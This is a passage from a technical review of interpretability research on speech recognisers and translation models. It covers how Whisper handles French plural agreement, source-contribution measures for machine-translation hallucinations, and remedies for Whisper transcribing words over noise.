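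Value Zeroing and the vector norms give largely the same result here, and the pattern holds for the other models in each family. Raw attention weights are nearly uniform and show almost nothing, much as with BERT.

Mohebbi and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the target's representation whether it was singular or plural. In the XLSR models, accuracy jumps in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, where the cue's contribution is also high. In Whisper's encoders, accuracy rises gradually, with a jump at layer 20 of Whisper-medium. In the decoders, accuracy is close to perfect, but it is also very high when the decoder's weights are random, probably because the probe can recognise the written form "livres" directly. The decoder result therefore does not help to locate the source of the grammatical number.

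Not all the encoder results support a strict division of labour between encoder and decoder. The gap between the two narrows as Whisper gets larger, so the bigger encoders represent grammatical number, though the decoder may not use it.

There is some reason to doubt that the middle-layer peak in the XLSR models comes from training on transcripts. For *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and a related model, HuBERT, on 831 hours of Dutch without any text. One of their tests used homophones, many of them singular and plural forms such as "brigade" and "brigaden". It compared three recordings with the same pronunciation, two of them of the same written word, and checked whether the model represented those two as more alike. In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 models, information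 about words and grammar was mostly concentrated in layer 7, a similar relative depth to the peaks in XLSR-53. A second round of HuBERT training, with targets taken from the first model's own representations, changed the pattern, so the depth depends on the training objective. They also warn that words with the same phonetic transcription may still differ slightly in pronunciation. If that is true of French plurals, the sound of the noun might help a recogniser a little.

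### Silencing the spoken cue and blanking the written one

Ablation gives the clearest evidence of different routes. Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the spoken cue, replaced the written cue in the decoder's input with an unknown token, or did both. They then measured how much the model's confidence in the target word fell. As a control, they silenced the target itself.

| Change to the input | Whisper | XLSR models |
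|---|---|---|
| Silence the spoken cue | Hardly any fall | Large fall |
| Blank the written cue | Large fall | Not applicable |
| Do both | Large fall | Not applicable |

When the researchers silenced the spoken "les", Whisper still had the correct written one. Whisper ordinarily needs the sound to write "les" in the first place, but the test shows that once the determiner is written, the spelling of the noun no longer depends much on hearing the determiner. In the opposite test, the researchers blanked the written cue and left the recording complete. The number is then still audible whenever the cue itself is unambiguous, but Whisper does not recover it well enough to keep its confidence.

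This test has two gaps. An unknown token is unusual in the middle of a transcript, and the researchers did not blank a different word to see how much of the fall in confidence came from that alone. They also measured confidence in the correct word, not the choice between "livre" and "livres", so confidence in "livres" could fall because "livre" gained or because several unrelated words did. The BERT study compared the two candidate forms, which is better suited to agreement. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for speech. It highlights the parts of a recording that led a speech translation model to render "curious" as the feminine "curiosa" instead of the masculine form, and the same method would suit French plurals.

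### Does Whisper's encoder ignore context?

Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that the encoder leaves context mainly to the decoder. The strongest evidence against generalising this comes from *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made 700 synthetic recordings in which the speaker says an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper-large-v3 wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced activations in parts of the model with ones recorded on white noise. Patches in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and patches in the decoder in 126. If the encoder handled only sound, patching it with noise should have made the transcripts worse.

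Of the 136 cases that could be repaired at all, about 120 could be repaired by a patch on either side alone. The experiment shows that the encoder carries some of the expectation, but not which side matters more. Glazer and colleagues also tested Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a large language model to a frozen copy of the same Whisper encoder, and it made 251 such errors. Since the encoder is the same, the extra errors must come from what follows it.

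I think these findings are compatible with the French ones if the claim about Whisper is kept narrow.

"Lice" and "rice" sound different, and context favours "rice" because of its meaning. An encoder could represent which meaning is likely and still leave the French plural "s" to the decoder, since the plural depends on grammar and the noun sounds the same with or without it. The French study tested nothing larger than Whisper-medium, and its probes found more number information in the larger encoders, so Whisper-large-v3 may rely less on its decoder for number agreement.

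### How far to trust these measurements on speech

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested whether explanations of speech models stay the same when the models' answers barely change. They fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 model nine times on each task, changing only the random seed. The nine versions gave almost identical answers, so a reliable method should highlight much the same parts of a recording in all of them. For each pair of versions, they compared the 20% of input elements with the highest scores. With four standard methods, the overlap was mostly below 60%, and adding up the scores for each word afterwards did not help.

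The exception was removing whole words from the recording, which gave much higher agreement on spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. The silencing test on French cues is similar, which counts in its favour. But Shen and colleagues tested classifiers rather than recognisers, and did not include Value Zeroing. An explanation can also be consistent between versions without being faithful.

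The cross scores are also harder to interpret because the encoder has already mixed the frames by the time the decoder draws on them. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by comparing cross-attention weights with the results of *SPES* (2024), a method that repeatedly masks patches of the recording's spectrogram (its energy by time and frequency) and records how the output probabilities change. In the paper's English recogniser, cross-attention averaged over all layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the importance of the original audio. Masking the encoder's output instead raised the correlation to 0.75. The difference roughly indicates how far the encoder had moved information away from the frames where it began.

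Papi and colleagues treat their correlations as the share of relevance that cross-attention captures, which is why they call it a "half explanation". This overstates the share, since a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about a third of the variance. Their result concerns attention weights, which the French study had already found uninformative, but any cross score that assigns encoder frames to words by time has the same problem. The contrast between silencing and blanking does not depend on the encoder's frames staying in place, so it is the safer basis for the conclusion about Whisper.

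### The same transcript, different errors

Whisper and XLSR-53 both write "les livres" correctly, so their transcripts match. But if they get the plural by different routes, they should fail in different ways. Suppose a cough covers "les". If Whisper writes "le" instead, it should then write "livre", giving "Elle a perdu le livre", which is grammatical but has the wrong meaning. XLSR-53 doesn't use the determiner it has written to spell the noun, so the two can disagree more easily, as in "le livres". Both words still depend on the same damaged audio, so they may often go wrong together.

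This is an inference, because Mohebbi and colleagues kept only correct transcripts. A direct test would leave the recording intact, replace "les" with "le" in the text Whisper has written, and count how often "livre" follows. A real determiner would also be a less unusual input than the unknown token. If Whisper still wrote "livres" most of the time, the written cue would matter less than the blanking test suggests.

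Such errors are easy to miss in the usual statistics. In the example, writing "le livre" for "les livres" gets two of the five words wrong but only two of the 23 characters, counting spaces. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that a French transcript can have a low character error rate and still contain errors in number, gender or tense.

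Written context also affects newer recognisers. *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR on Mandarin puns, including words that share every syllable and tone with a more common word. Adding relevant context to the written prompt generally helped the model choose the intended characters over the common ones, though the effect depended on the prompt's wording. A mistaken prompt could therefore push the model towards the wrong spelling, and the audio would not correct it because both words sound the same.

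## Machine translations unrelated to the source sentence

Whisper uses the determiner it has already written to spell a French noun, which is harmless when the determiner is right. Researchers have long suspected that a similar dependence on earlier output can cause a machine translation model to stop using its input altogether and produce a hallucination.

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) distinguishes three types of hallucination. A fully detached hallucination has nothing to do with the source. For example, a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows to the view becomes "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A strongly detached hallucination keeps a little of the source. In one case, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm becomes a description of a hotel in Stockholm. An oscillatory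 hallucination repeats words or phrases. Omissions and mistranslated names do not count as hallucinations, because those translations still follow the source, even if badly.

The usual explanation is that the model relies too much on the prefix (the words it has already generated) and too little on the source. After "The staff were", any language model trained on hotel reviews could finish the sentence without using the German source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that nobody had measured this reliance directly. This requires a method that divides the influence on each output token between the source and the prefix, and the source's share is called the source contribution.

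### Two ways to divide a token between source and prefix

Voita and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method first developed for image models. It starts from the score of the word that the model ranks highest and passes that score back through the network as "relevance". Each unit hands its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied, so the total stays the same all the way down:

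$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = f \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

Here $f$ is the word's score and $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$.

Suppose a unit holds a relevance of 1 and its three inputs supplied 3, 1 and −2. Voita and colleagues count only positive amounts, so the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The softmax, the normalisation and the residual connections do not fit this rule, and for them the method uses a linear approximation. In every decoder layer some relevance passes through cross-attention into the encoder and ends up on the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix. With the total set to 1, every generation step $t$ satisfies

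$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

A fixed total makes the shares easy to compare, but the source contribution can fall merely because the prefix supplied more. The first word has no prefix, so its source contribution is 1 by definition, even if it opens a hallucination. Voita and colleagues decided to ignore negative amounts after looking at heat maps, because the patterns did not look reasonable when both signs had equal weight, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

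The other method is ALTI+, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, built from the ALTI score described earlier. With $T_i(x_j)$ for the vector that position $j$ adds to an attention block's output $y_i$, the ALTI score is:

$$c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

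Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In a decoder layer, ALTI+ first applies this to cross-attention, splitting the contribution between the encoder's outputs and the residual connection. The residual connection carries what self-attention collected from the prefix, so ALTI+ then divides the residual connection's share among the prefix positions.

ALTI+ also credits the source with what the words already written have absorbed from it in lower layers. If $c^{(l)}_{t,\text{src}}$ is what position $t$ takes directly from the encoder in layer $l$, the total source contribution is

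$$S^{(l)}_t = c^{(l)}_{t,\text{src}} + \sum_{j} c^{(l)}_{t,j}\, S^{(l-1)}_j$$

In a two-layer decoder where every position takes 0.6 from the source in the first layer and 0.3 in the second, the source's total contribution is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the prefix contributes the remaining 0.28. Unlike LRP, ALTI+ ignores the feed-forward layers and the final step that turns a representation into word scores, so it measures what went into the last representation but not which parts favoured the chosen word.

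Ferrando and colleagues checked the cross-attention part of their method against human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English one. The error rate was 47.7% for attention weights, 41.4% for vector norms and 38.8% for their method's scores. Much of the difference comes from the marker at the end of the source sentence. Like BERT's separator token, it receives large attention weights but contributes almost nothing, and the weight on it rises when the model gets its information from the prefix.

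### Hallucinations induced through the prefix

To provoke hallucinations, Voita and colleagues gave an English-French model prefixes taken from the translations of other sentences. The source contribution fell sharply at every later position, even when the prefix was a single token.

A translation model normally learns by continuing correct translations, so it gets no practice in continuing its own mistakes, a mismatch called exposure bias. Minimum risk training avoids this by scoring whole translations the model generates. Earlier work had found that this method reduces hallucinations, and Voita and colleagues found that it raises the source contribution, most clearly after an unrelated prefix. Increasing the training data from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs also raised the source contribution, and all these results fit the hypothesis.

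Ferrando and colleagues inserted a marker for an unknown word into the prefix of a German-English model. They counted a translation as a hallucination when its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference on a 100-point scale, fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The source sentence contributed much less in these cases, as measured by ALTI+.

Both experiments disturb the prefix and then find that the prefix matters more. This is a weak test, because once the experimenter has written half of an unrelated sentence, the source is little help in predicting the next word. In ordinary use the model writes its own prefix, so something must go wrong before that prefix is unrelated to the source.

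### Hallucinations that nobody provoked

Dale, Voita and colleagues tested the idea in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), using 3,415 German-English translations that professional translators had annotated for Guerreiro and colleagues. They count 323 as hallucinations (Guerreiro and colleagues give 294), 1,044 as lesser errors and the rest as correct. For each translation, they averaged the ALTI+ source contribution over all output tokens and treated a low average as a sign of possible hallucination.

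The table gives two measures in percent. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations. Log-probability is the model's average confidence in its own words. The other three detectors are separate models: COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LaBSE compares the meaning of sentences across languages, and XNLI predicts whether source and translation imply each other.

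| Detector | Fully detached: precision | All: precision | Fully detached: AUC | All: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution | 67.4 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 84.9 |
| Log-probability | 31.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| LaBSE | 70.3 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 91.7 |
| XNLI | 60.4 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 90.9 |
| COMET-QE | 6.0 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 70.2 |

In detecting fully detached hallucinations, source contribution has more than twice the precision of log-probability and comes close to LaBSE, which was trained specifically to match translations. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis because these hallucinations occurred without anyone altering the prefix.

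The advantage disappears when all hallucinations are included. About 9.5% of the translations in the set are hallucinations, so a precision of 12.5% is only slightly better than flagging at random. Catching 90% of them requires flagging roughly 2,300 of the 3,415 translations with source contribution, compared with 2,100 with log-probability and 1,100 with LaBSE.

Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole translation causes the problem. Suppose ordinary tokens have a source contribution of 0.6 and invented ones 0.3. A 20-token translation with five invented tokens then averages 0.525, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Their data offer some support, since the scores of strongly detached hallucinations form two groups, one near the fully detached cases and one near the lesser errors. Scoring only the worst stretch of each translation would be an obvious thing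 to try.

How the translations were chosen also affects the comparison. Guerreiro and colleagues selected them with ten existing detectors, including log-probability and COMET-QE but not source contribution, LaBSE or XNLI. The set therefore contains many correct translations that log-probability wrongly marked as suspicious, but it contains correct translations with an unusually low source contribution only if another detector picked them. This probably makes source contribution look better than it is, though it is hard to say by how much.

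Dale and colleagues also used the score to replace bad translations. They had the model retranslate each sentence ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and kept the version with the highest source contribution. Three annotators judged the results for 200 sentences.

| Choice of translation | Hallucinations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 20% |
| Highest source contribution | 22% | 49% |
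| Highest COMET-QE | 22% | 54% |
| Highest LaBSE | 16% | 56% |

Source contribution matches COMET-QE on hallucinations without needing a second model, which is useful for languages that have no good quality estimator. However, the human evaluation did not test picking a translation at random. Guerreiro and colleagues had found that most hallucinations are unstable and that the same model often translates the sentence correctly on another attempt, so trying again may account for much of the fall from 53% to 22%. Source contribution was also poor at ranking ordinary translations. On less serious errors, its choices scored well below those of COMET-QE on an automatic quality metric (−0.39 against −0.14). A translation can draw heavily on the source and still be wrong, for instance about a person's gender.

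### A result in the other direction

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, changed the source sentence but not the prefix. They took 50,000 English sentences from the training data of an English-Chinese model and misspelled some words, capitalised some, or inserted a random token at the beginning. They kept the cases where this turned a reasonable translation into one that shared almost no words with it, which gave 623 pairs from misspelling, 270 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion. In one pair, removing a few letters from a sentence about American elections changed its translation into a notice about website administrators deleting comments.

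Measured by LRP, the source contribution was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in the normal translations, by about 0.1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis of low source contribution does not hold for hallucinations that a model actually generates. That conclusion is too broad, given what Dale and colleagues had found, but the result is evidence against a general rule that hallucinations have low source contribution.

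A better sign was how the source contribution was spread. In a normal translation it moves from word to word as the translation proceeds. In the hallucinations it stayed on much the same few source words, often near the beginning of the sentence. To measure this, Xu and colleagues list the contributions of all source tokens at step $t$ as a vector $\mathbf{R}_t$ and compare neighbouring steps:

$$s = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \cos\left(\mathbf{R}_t,\, \mathbf{R}_{t+1}\right)$$

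They also average over windows of two or three steps and take the highest value. Hallucinations stuck in a repeating loop scored 3.16 standard deviations higher than normal translations, and those without loops scored 2.16 higher. The second result matters because repetition alone could explain the first, since a repeated word may well draw on the same source word. But when attention weights replaced LRP, the loop-free hallucinations scored 1.10 standard deviations lower than normal translations, so the finding depends on the choice of measure.

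The total source contribution and the similarity between steps can vary independently, as a made-up example shows. Two source words contribute 0.6 and 0.1 to the first output token. If they contribute 0.1 and 0.6 to the second, the cosine similarity is 0.32, and if they contribute 0.6 and 0.1 again, it is 1. The total source contribution is 0.7 at every step in both cases. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors, so multiplying all the source contributions at one step by the same positive factor doesn't change it. A model can therefore have a normal total source contribution and still use the wrong source words at a given step.

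Xu and colleagues next trained a small classifier on induced hallucinations and applied it to natural ones. Its AUC was 96.5 on English-Chinese TED talks and 91.4 on German-English legal texts. Removing the measure of how static the contributions were lowered these figures to 80.0 and 76.6, while removing the features for which source positions contributed hardly changed them. All of the classifier's features were either normalised over the source or based on the cosine, so none measured the total source contribution. The study therefore does not show whether natural hallucinations have a high or a low source contribution.

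### What could explain the conflict

| Study | Measure | Languages | Origin of the hallucinations | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | LRP | English-French | Unrelated prefix | Lower |
| Ferrando and colleagues | ALTI+ | German-English | Unknown word in prefix | Lower |
| Dale and colleagues | ALTI+ | German-English | Natural | Lower, mainly if fully detached |
| Xu and colleagues | LRP | English-Chinese | Small changes to source | Slightly higher |
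| Xu and colleagues | LRP | German-English, English-Chinese | Natural | Not tested |

The choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, because LRP did show a fall in the source's influence when Voita and colleagues supplied an unrelated prefix. It might still disagree with ALTI+ on natural hallucinations. Xu and colleagues also cut each output off after 15 tokens. The prefix's influence normally grows as a translation gets longer, so they may have missed the part where a hallucination stops depending on the source.

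The severity of the hallucinations seems an unlikely explanation. Dale and colleagues found the lowest source contributions in fully detached translations, but the induced hallucinations also had almost nothing in common with the correct translations. Language pair and training data may matter more. Ferrando and colleagues found much lower source contributions when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the reverse direction.

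The most convincing difference is the cause of the hallucination. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trace hallucinations after small source changes to rare training examples that the model has memorised, and natural ones to noise in the training data. If a misspelled word triggers a memorised sentence, the model would probably keep drawing on that word, which would give a high and static source contribution. A natural hallucination such as the one about friendly staff could instead consist of common phrases and depend little on the source. Guerreiro and colleagues found that fully detached hallucinations contain long stretches of text that appear often in the training data, although only 4 of the 44 distinct hallucinations were exact copies of a training translation.

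Testing one model with both measures would show why the findings conflict. The German-English model and its annotated translations already exist, so one could compute LRP and ALTI+ for the natural hallucinations, then apply the source changes of Xu and colleagues to the same model and repeat the measurements on whole outputs. If both measures fell for natural hallucinations and rose for induced ones, the cause of the hallucination would explain the conflict. If LRP and ALTI+ disagreed about the same translations, the choice of measure would explain it.

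Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk come close to this test in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026). They used the annotated German-English data to measure how far cross-attention shifts along the source sentence from one output token to the next. The average shift was 0.082 in hallucinations and 0.124 in correct translations, so attention is static in natural hallucinations too. The effect was strongest in fully detached translations, where attention tended to peak at the same source position at every step. A detector based on this effect reached an AUC of 95.7 for fully detached translations, 67.2 for strongly detached ones and 50.8, about chance, for repetitive ones.

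Their study supports half of what Xu and colleagues found but cannot test the other half, which concerns how much the decoder uses the source in total. Cross-attention weights over the source always sum to one, however little of it the decoder uses, so they cannot measure that total. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), whose method their study extends, has the same limitation because it looks for unusual distributions of attention over the source words.

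Onyshchuk and colleagues also tested their attention-based detector on summaries, where it reached only 57–58% balanced accuracy (50% is chance). They argue that an unfaithful summary often draws on the right passage but misreports it. That kind of error would not show up in how much the model draws on the source or which source words it uses.

### Translation by large language models

These studies used small encoder-decoder translators, but much translation now runs on decoder-only language models. Their prompts can include instructions and worked examples as well as the source sentence, so a prediction that relies too little on the source does not necessarily rely too much on the prefix.

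*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Tower, which is Llama-2 trained further for translation. Each prompt contained five example translations before the sentence to translate. In one failure, Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word, and the source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that example. Low source contribution again accompanied a detached translation, but here the competing text came from the prompt rather than the model's own output.

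Zaranis and colleagues also found that earlier examples contribute more than later ones. In the models not trained on parallel translations, the first example contributed most in over 95% of cases. Some of this may come from the method, because ALTI multiplies its tables across layers as rollout does, and in decoders rollout favours early tokens. When they put a task description at the start of the prompt, it received little credit, which suggests that position is not the only cause. But they sum contributions over tokens, so the description could also have received less credit because it is shorter than a translated example. Any bias towards early tokens would also lower the measured contribution of the source sentence, which comes after all the examples. It is therefore safer to compare translations under the same prompt format than to read the numbers as absolute shares.

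More recent work deals mostly with what these hallucinations look like and how to prevent them. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) reports that language models add text that is often only partly detached from the source, which makes it harder to detect than repetition. If the German-English results carry over, an average source contribution works worst on this kind of text. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) widens the definition of hallucination to include output in the wrong language, refusals and irrelevant text. A refusal may depend heavily on the source if something in the sentence triggered it.

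In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), 2,178 English sentences led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so in each of the other target languages. The source wording alone is evidently not enough to cause a hallucination, so the target language must be part of the explanation.

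*Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examines words that language models invent when translating into Irish. A model could build such a word from the English word it is translating. Source contribution would then be high and attention would be in the right place, so catching the error would require checking whether the Irish word exists.

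## Speech recognisers that transcribe words nobody said

A speech recogniser often receives audio with no speech in it, and the correct transcript is then empty. Whisper frequently writes something anyway, such as "thank you" for the sound of a jackhammer. It also gets stuck repeating a phrase, or replaces a spoken word with a likelier one that sounds similar, and these errors can look much the same in a transcript as words invented from noise.

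Koenecke and colleagues (2024), cited in Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), ran a test on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used to study aphasia, a language impairment. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these invented passages were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented passages were more common when speakers paused for longer.

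### Text over noise

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper-large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise up to four seconds long. They counted any non-empty transcript as a hallucination, and Whisper hallucinated on 99.97% of the clips. Conformer-CTC-Large, a recogniser without a generative decoder, produced text for 13.52%. This suggests that Whisper's decoder contributes to the hallucinations, although the two models differ in other ways too. A CTC recogniser can output a blank for every frame, while Whisper's decoder has to produce an end-of-text token to stop.

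The most common transcript was "so", which Whisper produced for 55.2% of the clips. It cannot continue earlier text, because the decoder's input at that point holds only a few markers, such as those for the language and the task. Longer inventions are often stock phrases. Zolkepli merged public lists of Whisper's hallucinations into 40,891 phrases, such as "thank you for watching", and 53.6% of Whisper-large-v3's output on real recordings without a voice exactly matched one of them. Phrases like these must come from the model's parameters.

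The sound can still influence which words appear. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives the examples of a barking dog transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". None of these studies measured source contribution, but it could well be high in such cases, as it was when a misspelled word caused an unrelated translation.

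The decoder can also continue from the words it has already written. Glazer and colleagues passed the output of intermediate encoder layers to Whisper's decoder, skipping the layers above. One recording begins "Yes, I need repose. Many things have agitated me today". Given the output of layer 26, the decoder took the opening words from the audio and continued them fluently, writing "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

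### Three head numbers, 96 heads

Wang and colleagues then looked for the part of the decoder that produces text when the model is given noise. They masked the decoder's self-attention heads, numbered 0 to 19, one number at a time and then in combination. They also measured the word error rate (WER) on the two test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

| Masked heads | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech | Noise clips with text |
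|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12% | 4.07% | 99.97% |
| 1, 11 | 3.80% | 6.07% | 70.03% |
| 6, 11 | 2.37% | 4.66% | 57.08% |
| 1, 6 | 5.70% | 5.48% | 50.16% |
| 0, 1, 6, 11 | 15.87% | 21.39% | 28.91% |
| 1, 6, 11 | 3.57% | 5.98% | 24.10% |

They conclude that 3 of the decoder's 20 heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations. But the decoder has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 layers, or 640 in total. When they describe their later fine-tuning, they refer to heads 1, 6 and 11 of each layer. If the masking used the same numbering, as seems likely, the 3 heads are actually 96, or 15% of the total.

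The claim of localisation is considerably weaker because masking "head 6" removes one head from each of the 32 layers, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the heads together with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, so head 6 in one layer has no special relation to head 6 in another. The effect could come from one or two of the 32 masked heads, or from many of them. Masking the head in one layer at a time would help to distinguish these possibilities.

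The heads' effects also aren't additive. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than masking head 1 alone, and adding head 0 to the best combination made hallucination worse and ruined speech recognition. Because the heads interact, "75% of the hallucinations" is the effect of one combination and cannot be divided among its members. Wang and colleagues also report that masking any of 12 other head numbers increased hallucination, which they take as a sign that those heads are robust to noise. But the starting rate was 99.97%, so the increase was at most about three clips.

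The result also doesn't show that Whisper was relying on its earlier words. When it writes "so" at the start of a transcript, self-attention can draw only on the markers and any audio information that cross-attention has added to their representations.

Fine-tuning the heads worked better than masking them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the heads with these three numbers, using 105 hours of noise with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the hallucination rate was 15.51% and WER on clean speech was 2.19%, almost the same as before. Fine-tuning the whole decoder for three passes cut hallucination to 0.01% but raised WER to 100%, as would be expected if the model had stopped producing text. They did not report fine-tuning heads with three other numbers, so it is unclear whether the choice of heads mattered or whether it was enough to train a small part of the decoder.

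### The model can tell noise from speech

Whisper's internal representations of speech and noise differ even when it transcribes the noise as words. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on the decoder's representations of 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes were 100% accurate in layers 10 to 28.

The probes read the representation at the last token, after Whisper had finished the transcript, so they could have learned to recognise the transcript's text. A stock phrase looks different from a sentence in an audiobook. In another test, Glazer and colleagues guarded against part of this by matching the lengths of the texts. The probe in that test separated Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones with 93.4% accuracy on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice. But a high error rate can come from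 misheard words as well as invented ones, so this is not strictly a test for hallucination.

Better evidence comes from the encoder, which runs before the decoder writes anything. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that linear classifiers could detect signs of hallucination in the encoder's activations, most clearly in the deeper layers. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few learned features. Adjusting these features to change the activations reduced Whisper-large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%. This shows that changing the encoder's activations affects what Whisper writes, which the classifiers alone could not show.

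Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala intervened in the decoder instead. Whisper's decoder estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and the official software discards the transcript if this exceeds 0.6. They compared decoder states for noise clips that led to text with states for clips that Whisper had correctly rejected, and extracted the main directions in which the two groups differed. During transcription, they remove those directions from the decoder's state $h$:

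$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h B^{\top})\,B$$

The rows of $B$ are the directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much of them to remove. In Whisper-large-v3, four directions were removed at layer 28, and only when the first pass gave a no-speech probability of at least 0.05. This reduced the share of UrbanSound8K clips for which the model produced text from 76.08% to 2.74%. The no-speech probability rose for many noise clips, so the software's existing filter caught them. For these clips, the information needed to reject the recording was already in the model but had too little weight.

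It is less clear whether exploiting this requires looking inside Whisper. WhisperX, which removes stretches without speech before Whisper receives the audio, still produced text for 5.24% of clips on average across three noise collections, compared with 4.09% for the projection. But its word error rate on clean speech was 2.67%, against 6.17% for the projection, which wrongly discarded 2.86% of those recordings. External detectors vary in quality, though, and Wang and colleagues cite one that classified only 61% of clips correctly on a standard set of environmental sounds.

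### Training the model to write nothing

Some software for running Whisper leaves out the model's no-speech filter, which is one reason Zolkepli prefers to change the weights. Training on noise with empty transcripts is the obvious method, but it can also teach a model to drop real speech. A Malay version of Whisper trained with added noise wrote words on only 16.7% of silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of stock phrases that a voice had spoken, compared with 68.0% for the version of Whisper it was built from.

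Zolkepli therefore had a speech synthesiser read the stock phrases aloud and added 22,845 of these recordings to the training data, with the phrases as their transcripts. The model then had to learn when "thank you for watching" was in the audio and when it wasn't. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included these recordings, the model trained with them produced fewer words on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and was better at recovering spoken phrases in 32.

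On a small set of 42 silent clips, the best version wrote words for one (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). On 4,421 real recordings without a voice, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%, which is still high. The share of spoken phrases it recovered rose from 69.8% to 82.7%, but its average character error rate across 58 languages worsened from 0.305 to 0.398.

These results raise a doubt about the repair by Wang and colleagues, which also used only noise with empty transcripts. The repaired model's low WER on audiobooks does not show that it would still transcribe a short "thank you" between two stretches of noise.

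Zolkepli also compared training the attention weights alone with training the feed-forward layers as well. With the spoken phrases included, adding the feed-forward layers reduced words over noise in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13.3 percentage points. This does not establish Zolkepli's conclusion that learning to stop "lives in the feed-forward layers", because the best place to repair a model need not be where the error arises, and Wang and colleagues achieved a large reduction by training attention heads alone. But feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, so if they do contribute to the error, a map of which positions the model drew on would not show their contribution.

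The remedies for Whisper-large-v3 are hard to rank because the studies count different things. For instance, on the same 42 silent clips, Zolkepli found words in 61.9% of transcripts but at least a punctuation mark in all of them.

| Study | What changes | What counts as an error | Before | After | WER, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 96 attention heads | Any text | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
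| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Decoder state at layer 28 | Text left after the no-speech filter | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Zolkepli | Attention and feed-forward weights | Words | 99.9% | 47.8% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

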